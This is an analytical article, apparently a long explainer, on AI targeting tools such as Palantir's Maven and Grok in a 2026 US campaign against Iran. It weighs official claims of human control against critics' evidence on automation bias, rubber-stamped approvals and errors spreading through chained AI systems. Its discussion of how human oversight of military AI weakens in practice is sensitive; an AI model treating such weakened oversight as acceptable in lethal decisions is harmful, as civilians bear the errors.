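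At Palantir's conference in March, chief executive Alex Karp told reporters that the company's products were integrated with Anthropic and would "probably" be integrated with other language models. CSIS also quotes Michael as later saying that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not "just turn on a few other models". Even after SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had agreed to provide AI on classified networks, CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, would be added to Maven.

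Some evidence points to an earlier start for Grok, but on other networks. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) reported in January that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth expected Grok to go live inside the department later that month. Axios reported that it was available on the military's unclassified systems by late February. An officer could have used it there to look up public information about Iran, but that would not mean Grok was part of Maven.

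Announcements about Grok also tended to come well before its delivery. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) cites a Pentagon press release on AI agreements for classified networks that is dated 1 May, more than three weeks after the ceasefire. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok joined GenAI.mil, the department-wide portal for generative AI, only at the end of August.

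The remaining possibility is that Grok entered Maven in the second half of March and Stanley's 96 hours came after that. The strike counts make this less likely but don't rule it out. CENTCOM had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, or about 460 a day. The total after 38 days was a little over 13,000, so the average for the rest of the campaign was about 290 a day. Stanley's figure works out to 500 a day, which is close to the early pace but about 1.7 times the later average. If the 96 hours were the first four days, the "frontier workflows" that Stanley praised to protect xAI's power supply probably ran on Claude.

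Stanley wrote the declaration to support a motion to keep the turbines running, and he warned that limits on xAI's energy or computing capacity would "severely" affect many of the department's tools. Because he was under oath, he had good reason not to state anything false, but he also had a reason to make Grok sound as important as possible.

The declaration is much better evidence about June, when Stanley swore that Grok was already in use within Maven, and he was in a position to know. The lawyers' memorandum also cites him as saying that Grok was one of just three models suitable for critical operations across Secret and Top Secret networks. If Grok helped with any US strikes on Iran, they were therefore more likely the smaller ones from the summer onward than those of the first two weeks. Even that would be an inference, because Stanley described Maven as a platform for "targeting, intelligence,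 readiness, and recruitment", and a language model inside it might be used mostly for personnel records.

### Threat warnings for aircrews

The most specific official account of an AI tool in the campaign concerns warning aircraft crews, not choosing targets. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 12 May that his people realized on the first day of the war that Iranian defenses endangered US aircraft. These included MQ-9 Reapers, large armed drones that crews fly from ground control stations. A small team of specialists then used AI to get warnings to crews faster, according to Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026).

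Secrecy had slowed the warnings down. Intelligence from national agencies is often Top Secret because it could reveal how the US obtained it, while the systems that crews use may be cleared only for Secret information. Suppose an intercepted call reveals that an Iranian missile battery has moved to a certain valley. A crew needs to know the type of missile, the place and the time, but not that the US is listening to the battery commander's phone. Someone has to remove that detail before sending on the rest, and Conley said that getting such intelligence to a crew took human operators 20 to 30 minutes. With the new tool, nine crew members used AI "bots" to convert the data to Secret and make it available in two to three seconds.

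A Reaper covers roughly 100 kilometers in 20 to 30 minutes, enough to fly into range of a battery that someone in the intelligence community already knew about. The time saved could easily matter, even if the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The agencies still had to detect the battery and write the report before a bot could convert it, and the crew had to see the warning and turn.

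Conley said the team had put humans "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time". This means a person watches the system work and can intervene, but doesn't have to approve each step before the next one happens. This reduces human control, and Conley presented it as an advantage. Less control is easier to accept for a warning than for a strike, because a false warning usually does no more than send a crew on a detour.

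The tool could still do harm in other ways. If it removed too little, it could expose an intelligence source to anyone who captured or intercepted the message. If it removed too much, or garbled a location, a crew might fly toward the missile they were supposed to avoid. Nobody can read and check a message in two seconds, so the people supervising would probably notice such mistakes only afterwards. Conley did not give an error rate, name the model or say whether it was a language model. Simple software could do much of the work if the reports arrived with the place and the type of threat in separate fields.

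Conley's claim that the tool "saved a lot of aircraft over the last 60 days" is harder to assess. He said the command has data to support it but gave no figures. If a crew turns away from a missile battery, nobody can be sure that the battery would have fired, or hit. The usual method would be to compare losses before and after crews got the tool, but the team began on the first day of the war, so there is almost no earlier period of the war to compare. More than half of those 60 days also fell after the ceasefire, although Conley may have been using a round number for the whole war.

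The aircraft losses don't show whether the tool helped, because there might have been more without it. By mid-May Iranian fire had brought down an F-15E fighter and an A-10 attack plane and badly damaged an F-35, and Iran had reportedly destroyed some 24 Reapers. Friendly fire destroyed three more F-15s over Kuwait, which a faster warning about Iranian missiles would not have saved.

It is also uncertain which crews received the warnings. Air Force Times reports that they appeared in aircraft cockpits. HeliOps' *AFSOC chief says AI tool a success during Epic Fury* quotes Conley as referring to "a MQ-9 cockpit or a ground control station". The MQ-9 carries no crew, so this "cockpit" may be a room on the ground. Sending a message there is easier than sending it to a pilot flying over Iran, and the tool may have served both kinds of crew.

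Conley told the senators that analysts who go through drone video and other large collections of data also used AI. He said it let them share information across the intelligence community in seconds instead of hours. This resembles Project Maven's original purpose, but he did not say whether the tools were part of Maven. The Reapers were producing video and attacking at the same time, and he said they destroyed "hundreds of targets".

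Conley's testimony is good evidence that his command used both kinds of tool, because he was describing his own organization to the committee that oversees it. Later articles that repeat the two-to-three-second figure add no further evidence. Lt. Col. Patricia Brennan, an Air Force officer on a think tank fellowship, cites it in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, but her source is also a report of that testimony.

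### Anduril's Lattice

Brennan also writes that Lattice, a software platform made by the American defense company Anduril, "integrated sensor data to support situational awareness and autonomous operations" during the campaign. Maven also combines sensor data, which it shows on one screen, but the two systems may differ in their support for autonomous operations. Anduril designed Lattice partly to direct drones and other uncrewed machines, so that one person can give a task to several of them instead of steering each one.

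Brennan gives no source for the sentence, though the article links to sources for many of its other claims. A serving officer may well know about such a system from work and may not be free to explain how. But Brennan doesn't name a unit, a base or a type of drone, and "autonomous operations" could mean anything from a surveillance drone that follows a route by itself to a weapon that picks its own target. The sentence therefore isn't good evidence that US forces used autonomous weapons against Iran.

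## The official view: faster decisions, still made by people

US officials and Palantir executives defend the use of AI in the campaign with much the same argument. Sensors collect far more data than analysts can read, and software goes through it in seconds, so commanders can decide before the enemy reacts. People still make every decision to strike, and people and software that check each other make fewer mistakes than either would alone.

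Adm. Cooper gave the best-known version of the official view on 11 March in a five-minute video, U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM Commander Provides Update on Operation Epic Fury* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reported him saying that AI tools could turn work that used to take "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He repeated the argument at a Pentagon briefing on 16 April and said that humans were "always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

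Stanley has made the case at greater length, tracing it to 2016, when Defense Secretary Ashton Carter wanted a "third offset". The Pentagon uses "offset" to mean a technology that makes up for an enemy's greater numbers. Nuclear weapons were the first, and stealth and precision-guided munitions were the second. In the speech that Flecto transcribed, Stanley said Carter believed the third would be "decision advantage", which means making better decisions faster than the adversary.

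### More data than people can read

This part of the argument has the best public support, some of it from outside the Pentagon. Maxar estimated that an analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, said in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his staffs were often "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts.

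Stanley said analysts could spend 16 hours a day watching drone video, and that people who do this "get distracted, they miss things". Software can monitor the video without losing concentration and alert a person when something appears.

Votel was talking about the hunt for terrorists, who move around and hide among civilians. Many targets in Iran were bases and factories that planners had listed long before the war, and there was less need to read all the data on those within minutes. But too much data can also harm a prewar list, because if nobody has time to compare thousands of old entries with new images, some will be wrong by the time the war starts. In principle, software could make that comparison every week, but none of the officials has said publicly that Maven did so for Iran.

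### How much faster

Officials say these systems have made targeting much faster, but their figures vary. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee on 14 May that Maven and a related database, the War Data Platform, had compressed "targeting timelines from days into seconds". A page later he wrote that the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in CENTCOM's region had fallen from weeks to hours. In March he had said that the sequence in his demonstration "literally took hours" at first; according to Flecto's summary, it now takes minutes. The reported number of older systems that Maven replaced also varies, from "eight or nine" in March to "six, eight, ten" in September, when Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quoted the Pentagon's AI chief.

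The times could all be right if they cover different amounts of work. Suppose a staff used to need two days for a target, one to collect the data and one for the weaponeer, the lawyer and the commander to do their work. If software collects the data in ten seconds, that step becomes 8,640 times faster, but the whole process becomes only about twice as fast. To finish the whole process in seconds, the lawyer and the commander would also have to do their parts in seconds, and no official claims that they did.

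"Weeks to hours" is therefore more believable for the whole process, and "seconds" for the searches within it. Stanley has not published the measurements behind either figure. The best public support is an Army exercise in which about 20 people using Maven matched a cell of more than two thousand, though it is stronger evidence about staffing than about speed.

Speed is most useful in dynamic targeting, for example against a truck that fires a missile and drives away. According to Klare, officers also value speed because they can stop Iran from rebuilding what it has lost by choosing new targets quickly and without pause.

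The fall in Iranian fire is the closest thing to public evidence that this worked. On 10 March Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Iranian drone attacks had dropped 83 percent and ballistic missile attacks 90 percent since the operation began ten days earlier, DefenseScoop reported. Faster decisions are only one possible cause. Bombing depots that had been on file for years would also reduce Iranian fire, as would Iran choosing to save missiles.

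Stanley, whose office runs Maven, gives it much more credit than Cooper, the admiral who ran the campaign. Stanley wrote that the two systems had "enabled" US forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets. On the same day, Cooper's *Statement for the Record* (2026) described more than 13,500 strikes to the Senate without mentioning AI or Maven, and its passage on innovation was mainly about cheap attack drones. He attributed the results to "months of careful planning, built upon decades of experience", according to the hearing transcript (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Central Command*, 2026). Cooper had praised the AI tools a month earlier, however, so his testimony may understate the credit he gives them.

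### Who decides to strike

Officials agree that people make the decision. President Trump told Time magazine, "I wouldn't allow AI to do it," as quoted by Good Morning America (2026). Vice President J.D. Vance told Air Force Academy graduates that military personnel must have the final say, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans are responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

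An officer who approves a target without looking at it would satisfy Trump's rule but not the standards set by an admiral and a retired general. Adm. Frank Bradley, the special operations commander, said AI could determine targets but humans must be sure "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it" (Toropin 2026, *Special operations commander says while AI could determine targets, humans must be*). David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that AI may support the kill chain but should not control it. For him, the test is whether commanders and operators "retain appropriate human judgment over the use of force".

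Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in the UK and Europe, told the BBC that "there's always a human in the loop", and added, "That's the current set-up." When the BBC asked about officers who rubber-stamp Maven's output because their commanders are short of time, Mosley said, "That's really a question for our military customers," according to the interview as republished by MyJoyOnline. The Pentagon cited "operational security" and declined to tell the BBC who would be responsible if something went wrong.

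The human role can also be very small. In trials that Palantir representatives described to Rozouvan, a soldier approved targeting information on a phone or tablet and passed it on.

The claim that a person approved every strike on Iran is plausible because it matches Pentagon policy and the way Maven works in demonstrations. But the public has only officials' word for what happened in practice. Officials have not said how long officers spent on a target or how many recommendations the officers rejected. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* suggests that even some of the people who oversee the Pentagon lack this information. Rep. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told the outlet he was confident that a human was in the loop.

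### Whether people and software make fewer mistakes together

"Humans alone make mistakes. Machines alone make mistakes too," Stanley said at a conference in May, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. He said mistakes were the one thing about war that he was "very worried about". His solution is for software to process the data and a person to add context, experience and "legal intent", which he said should "drastically reduce the errors". He also said his office was diligently testing its algorithms. He did not explicitly discuss the civilians killed in Iran.

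This reasoning is sound if the person actually checks the software's work. Suppose a tired analyst working alone mislabels 5 objects in 100, and the software mislabels 10. If the analyst reviews the software's labels and catches 9 of the 10 mistakes, only 1 gets through, so the team does better than either alone. If the analyst has come to trust the labels (automation bias) and catches only 5, the team does no better than the analyst alone. If the analyst checks the labels against the same out-of-date record that caused the software's mistakes, all 10 may get through.

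No public test shows which of these cases is closest to Maven's use in Iran. Bloomberg's figures for recognizing tanks cover soldiers and Maven separately. Stanley told the House that advanced AI can process data faster than any analyst working alone and "often more accurately", but gave no numbers.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has called the campaign the first large one that AI really drove (Small Wars Journal, *The First AI-Driven War?*, 2026). He argues that speed improves the quality of planning. He told Fox News that planners can now make 30 attempts at a plan in the time they once needed for one, and that the result is "a more refined plan, a more accurate plan, a more lethal plan" (*Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*). He could well be right, because a staff that finishes a draft in an hour has time to find its faults. But it can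 also use that time to add targets, and officials who praise Maven in public usually cite the 13,000 targets, not the number of drafts or the targets removed after a second look.

When Fox asked about the school in Minab, Sankar said that, "if I was to speculate", the investigation would show that more sophisticated technology prevents such harm. He pointed out that only 6 percent of bombs hit their targets in the Second World War. Bombs have become far more accurate since then, mostly because guidance systems steer them to the chosen coordinates, but this doesn't protect a school if its coordinates are the ones chosen.

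Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, made a broader claim at the company's March conference. He said there was "not a single case" of a successful operation with few innocent deaths that did not involve software, and that Palantir was "in every single one of those fights". If so, its software was presumably also used in many of the fights that went badly, so the claim can't show that the software caused the good results. heise online's *Palantir defends its role in the kill chain* found no independently verifiable evidence for the success figures that speakers presented at the conference.

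Cooper told senators on 14 May that Minab was the only civilian casualty incident he was aware of in more than 13,600 strikes, according to the Miami Herald (2026). He also said that CENTCOM had not investigated any other allegation of civilian harm, and he confirmed that its team for preventing such harm had shrunk from ten people to one, the newspaper reports. His count would imply an extremely low error rate only if it were complete. Because CENTCOM would not have confirmed incidents it did not investigate, the count is very weak evidence of how often the strikes killed civilians.

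### What the usage figures measure

The Pentagon has published more about how much its staffs used Maven than about what they achieved with it. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that during the campaign, classified use rose 89 percent and unclassified use rose 38 percent from one month to the next. Peak daily use rose 4,425 percent, to about 20 billion tokens.

A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one, that a language model reads or writes. A large model performs billions of mathematical operations for each token, so Breaking Defense's description of tokens as individual operations is incorrect. A rise of 4,425 percent means the new peak was 45.25 times the old one, so the earlier peak was about 440 million tokens a day. At the usual rate of about three English words to four tokens, 20 billion tokens is about 15 billion words.

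Breaking Defense estimates that a heavy user of a commercial model, such as a programmer, might use 250,000 tokens a day. At that rate, it would take 80,000 people to use 20 billion tokens a day. In May, Stanley put the number of Maven users at just over 50,000, and many of them were surely not heavy users. Automated assistants probably account for much of the total. An assistant that reread a 50-page log, about 30,000 tokens, every minute to check for changes would use 43 million tokens a day. Fewer than 500 such assistants would use 20 billion, even if the log never contained anything important.

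The figures show that staffs relied heavily on the language model, and they support the claim that software reads text on a scale that people can't, but they don't show that anyone made a better decision. An officer who gets a poor answer and asks three more times uses more tokens than one who gets a good answer at once. War also gives every staff more to do, so use would have risen even if the tool were mediocre. Stanley says he asks nine questions about any AI project, including "How are you measuring success?" For Iran, the public measure has mostly been the number of targets struck. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the extra use produced.

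The number of users has grown too. James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, said that about 50,000 people used Maven in January. "Then Epic Fury kicks off, and now we're up to over 100,000," he said on 22 September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He attributed the growth to people wanting the software once they see what it can do.

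The war may have helped, but Maven was already growing at least as fast. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS, so the number rose about two and a half times in the eight months before January 2026 and doubled in the eight months after. The Pentagon was also rolling Maven out to all its commands and the National Guard Bureau, and people who get an account because their headquarters has adopted a program haven't necessarily judged it good. Stanley's claim of a "four-fold increase in users" is hard to reconcile with Mazol's numbers, unless he was counting from an earlier date or including only some users.

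Officials worry that they may not have enough computing power. "My biggest fear is really not the adversary at this point," Stanley said in May. "My biggest fear is, can we keep up?" Mazol called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges, because the department cannot use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data. Stanley also told the House that Iran had attacked commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones and missiles early in the war. Dependence on computing power weakens the official argument, because a command that lets software do the work of hundreds of analysts may not have those analysts when the software slows down or stops.

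Stanley also concedes that the Pentagon is much better at using data to find and strike targets than at using it to keep a long war supplied. At the September conference, more than 200 days into the war with Iran, he asked whether the Pentagon's supply chains could sustain a pace of 13,000 targets in 38 days for months or years. "That's a challenge," he said. His office is now trying to connect supply and procurement data so that the military can prepare for wars of 90, 120 or 180 days.

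## The critics' view: people cannot check targets at this speed

Officials stress that a person approves every strike, but critics say this protects nobody if that person has too little time to check the target. Witnesses made that argument to Congress on 16 September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

Critics argue that when software proposes targets faster, staff have less time for each one and rely more on the machine. Their approval then becomes a formality, critics say, and a flaw in the data or the software can affect many strikes before anyone notices it.

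### Less time for each target

Craig Jones of Newcastle University, who studies military lawyers, said AI recommends targets "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought", as quoted by Fortune (2026). That speed needn't be a problem if people have enough time to check a target before they approve it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the time they have "exceedingly small" in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), but gives no figure.

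The time available to check each target depends on how many people review targets and how many proposals they see. US forces struck about 340 targets a day during the 38 days. If 20 officers each spent ten hours a day reviewing those targets, they would have about 35 minutes per target. If software proposed 2,000 targets a day and the same officers had to find the good ones, they would have six minutes per proposal. CENTCOM has not disclosed the number of reviewers or proposals. The critics' argument applies mainly to dynamic targeting and to old entries that nobody had rechecked.

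Officials reply that software gives analysts more time to judge, because they no longer have to collect the data. Drew Cukor estimated that analysts used to spend only 3 percent of their time on analysis, or 18 minutes of a ten-hour day. If software did all the gathering, each analyst would have 33 times as long for analysis. The same staff could then handle ten times as many targets and still spend three times as long on each.

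But commanders can also use the saved time to cut staff. In the Army exercise where about 20 people using Maven matched a cell of more than two thousand, the larger group would have had the equivalent of 60 full-time analysts by Cukor's figures. The 20 Maven users would have had a third of that even if they did nothing but analysis. This comparison is too loose to be a serious estimate, because the numbers come from different settings and many of the two thousand were not analysts. Still, the official reply holds only if commanders keep enough people and don't use all the saved time to pursue more targets.

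Some of the staff cuts were unrelated to software. A commentary from Newcastle University (2026) says the US military spent more than a decade building an infrastructure to avoid civilian casualties, which the Trump administration has "almost totally dismantled". It also says the administration sidelined and fired lawyers who advise on targeting. These cuts, like the shrinking of CENTCOM's own civilian-harm team, would leave less time per target even without Maven.

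Global Security Review disputes the claim that people approve strikes within seconds and without meaningful review, pointing out that analysts verify the intelligence and lawyers review it. That describes the procedure but doesn't show how long anyone spent on it in March. Early reports also said Israeli officers had only seconds to judge each suspect proposed by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider those reports probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, a commander who accepts weak evidence can cause the same harm with a slow review as with a fast one.

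### How approval becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to errors of commission, such as when an officer accepts a yellow box around a truck full of drilling pipe, and errors of omission, such as when an officer overlooks a real launcher because the software drew no box around it.

Better software can make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. After 500 correct labels, checking the next one feels like a waste of time. Suppose a model mislabels 20 objects in 100 and a wary analyst catches 18 of the mistakes, so two get through. If a new version mislabels only 6, but the analyst now trusts it and catches 3, three get through.

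People can also err by rejecting a machine's correct output. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Staff who distrusted Maven on principle would not necessarily kill fewer civilians.

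Klare reports that Nilza Amaral, who works on global governance and security at the London think tank Chatham House, warned that approval "could end up just being a mere formality". Amaral was describing a risk, not something known to have happened in Iran. *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), a Chatham House commentary, says it is unclear exactly how and how much US forces were using Maven there.

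The first of Feldstein's two risks is that it becomes harder to ensure "meaningful human control" over what US forces strike. The phrase generally means that the person who approves a strike has the information, time and authority to refuse. Five seconds is too little time for an officer to use that authority, and even an hour is not enough if the officer lacks the necessary information because the record is eleven years old.

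In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that more time may not help people check targets if an AI agent has already interpreted the data. Davidovic discusses agents built on language models. These agents can plan their own steps, direct sensors and decide which sources to trust. In one example, a radar measures a vehicle at 45 miles per hour and a camera measures 38. The agent treats the readings as the same vehicle and attributes the difference to delay and viewing angle. An officer would then see one vehicle on the map. If there were really two, and the second was a family car, the officer could study the map for an hour without finding out.

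Davidovic concludes that nobody can justifiably use such agents to combine data or manage a battle where lives are at stake, now or in the foreseeable future. The argument is strongest for software that discards the original readings or makes them hard to find. If the officer can open the readings with one click, some control remains, although an officer in a hurry may not check them. Davidovic also says it is unclear how much progress militaries have made with such agents, so the argument may apply more to future wars than to the spring of 2026.

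### How one flaw can affect many strikes

The second risk Feldstein described to O'Connor is that software now does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations that "it is easy for design flaws to lead to outsized problems".

If 100 analysts each make one mistake, they will probably make different ones, and a colleague may catch some of them. But a detection model that mistakes a common type of water tower for a radar mast will do so wherever such a tower stands. Every analyst who uses the model will see the same wrong label, so asking a second analyst helps less than it used to. Once somebody discovers the flaw, though, developers can correct it for everyone.

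Errors can also pass from one program to the next. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described AI targeting to Democracy Now! as different algorithms "chained together", each with its own flaws. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Khlaaf's institute and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, illustrates this with a fictional attack. Algorithms scan satellite images of a town for unusual activity and flag twelve sites in a month. One is a disused community center where unmarked trucks come and go. The first program detects only a change in traffic, but the military already treats the site as a potential target. Later programs then look for more information about the site on the assumption that it is a target.

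Discussing the school in Minab, a Lawfare writer blames the Pentagon's "deeply flawed decision-making process for target selection", whether or not that process includes AI. This seems right about out-of-date records, which misled targeting staffs long before Maven. But it doesn't answer Feldstein, because software that works perfectly can still spread a bad record to more people more quickly.

### Checking the result afterwards

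Larry Lewis advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm and founded a center on AI at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up this kind of error.

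A slower review before the strike wouldn't necessarily prevent such errors. If every record wrongly lists a warehouse as belonging to a missile brigade, an officer can read them all and still not catch the mistake. An investigation after the strike can add information missing from the records, such as the names of the dead or an interview with the owner. Staff can then look for the same mistake elsewhere on the list. Without such investigations, Lewis said, a military can't know whether its tools make things better or worse.

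Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that after grave harm to civilians, the Pentagon should have to pause bombing, and allow an independent audit and account publicly for what happened before it resumes. No rule requires it to do so. Lewis also wants militaries to ask for software that helps prevent civilian harm, which he says they rarely do.

Of the critics' arguments, Lewis's has the best support from this war, because Adm. Cooper testified that CENTCOM had investigated no allegation of civilian harm except Minab. Feldstein and Amaral have to infer what officers did at their screens.

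### The West Point experiment

Researchers have studied automation bias in medicine and aviation for decades, but much less in soldiers. Kahn and colleagues describe their experiment as the first to measure it directly in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They had invited all 529 cadets in a compulsory course and offered a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. They compared the cadets they tested with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

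Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings, the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They told participants either that the adviser had been tested extensively or that testing was still under way.

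The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of the rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Both figures include rounds when the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

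Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. This is encouraging because it suggests officers would use information about a model's reliability if they had it.

The cadets' greater skill at the task may explain part of the gap. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The gap remains in the adjusted estimate, which accounts for practice scores, but the researchers say they can't prove that West Point's training caused it.

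They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would mean that distrust is a much more common problem than excessive trust. That figure is doubtful because the AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so cadets would have had to reject correct advice nearly nine times out of ten. The count probably includes many rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from a cadet's confidence in their first answer.

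The experiment is weak evidence about a targeting staff at war, for several reasons:

- Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A Maven user sees the yellow box first, and may never form an independent opinion.
- The advice was wrong half the time. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people become less careful with a tool that is nearly always right.
- The survey took a median of 12 minutes. An officer in March might have been on the third week of long shifts.
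- The experiment could not measure errors of omission, such as the launcher without a box.
- The main results compare cadets with the public, not people who had more time with people who had less. They therefore don't test the critics' central claim that speed makes the bias worse.

These results are evidence against the idea that automation bias is inevitable or that soldiers are especially prone to it, but they don't show that CENTCOM's officers avoided it.

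Lt. Col. Patricia Brennan, who credits AI with speeding up the campaign, argues in an article for The Washington Institute that human analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations, because mistakes could have harmful operational or strategic consequences. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the most effective safeguards make people verify the machine's output independently. A training exercise could have analysts label an image before they see Maven's label, or test whether they ask for a newer picture when a target file contains an old record. This training would help only if analysts also had time to make such checks during a war.

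### Somalia before and after Maven

The best-known attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians concerns Somalia, where US special operators began using its detection models in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures.

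| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a rise of about a third in deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

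If Maven helped US forces find more targets, they would probably carry out more strikes. But President Trump had also loosened the rules shortly before Maven arrived, by designating part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces there needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without AI.

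It's also uncertain how much the operators used Maven. According to Katrina Manson, they disconnected it at first, so some of the strikes in the second period may have involved no AI. To isolate Maven's effect, Airwars would have to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi acknowledges that drawing significant conclusions about its role is "nigh impossible".

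Shabibi claims, more modestly, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somalia figures support that, and they count against the claim that such software has already been shown to protect civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept, which published the study together, that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny reports no figures from the company to support this.

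The study is even weaker evidence about Iran, because Maven's models were much less accurate in 2017 and the operators in Somalia were mostly hunting members of an armed group, not bombing a state's bases.

### What records would settle it

Maven's logs could settle most of the argument about review. The most useful logs would show how long each officer had a target open before approving it, which images and records the officer looked at, and how often officers rejected a recommendation. Investigators would need to separate targets that staffs had studied before the war from those they found during it, because a one-minute check may be enough for an airfield that already has a detailed file.

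The rejection rate means little by itself. If officers rejected 2 percent of recommendations, the software might have been excellent or the officers might have approved whatever it proposed. Investigators would also have to examine a random sample of strikes to find out how many hit the wrong thing. If 1 in 1,000 did, the low rejection rate would look reasonable, but if 1 in 20 did, the critics would be right that approval had become a formality. A rejection rate that fell as the daily number of targets rose would also support the critics, though it could mean that the recommendations had improved.

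The Pentagon could also test its staffs directly. Airport security tests screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into baggage scans. Similarly, an exercise could put known false targets into Maven and measure how many of them officers approve when they review 50 targets a day and when they review 500. This would test the effect of speed, which neither the West Point experiment nor the Somalia study does.

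The Pentagon has published no such logs or tests for Iran, and it may not have all the records. Airwars (2026) and The Independent investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US airstrike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. But when the reporters asked, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes.

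## The strategic objection: striking more targets is not winning

A third group of writers accepts that Maven helped staffs find and strike targets quickly, but says this did little to get the US what it wanted from Iran. Shashank Joshi of The Economist, Steven Feldstein and the historian Kevin Baker have each made a version of this argument. They would still object to the way the US fought even if the Pentagon released full logs showing that officers had checked every target carefully.

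### What a target list leaves out

Joshi made this objection two weeks into the bombing, on a podcast transcribed in ChinaTalk's *Iran*. By then CENTCOM had struck about 6,000 targets and was announcing new totals almost daily. Joshi called this "operational excellence" but said the totals don't show whether the targets "have a causal mechanism for defeating the enemy".

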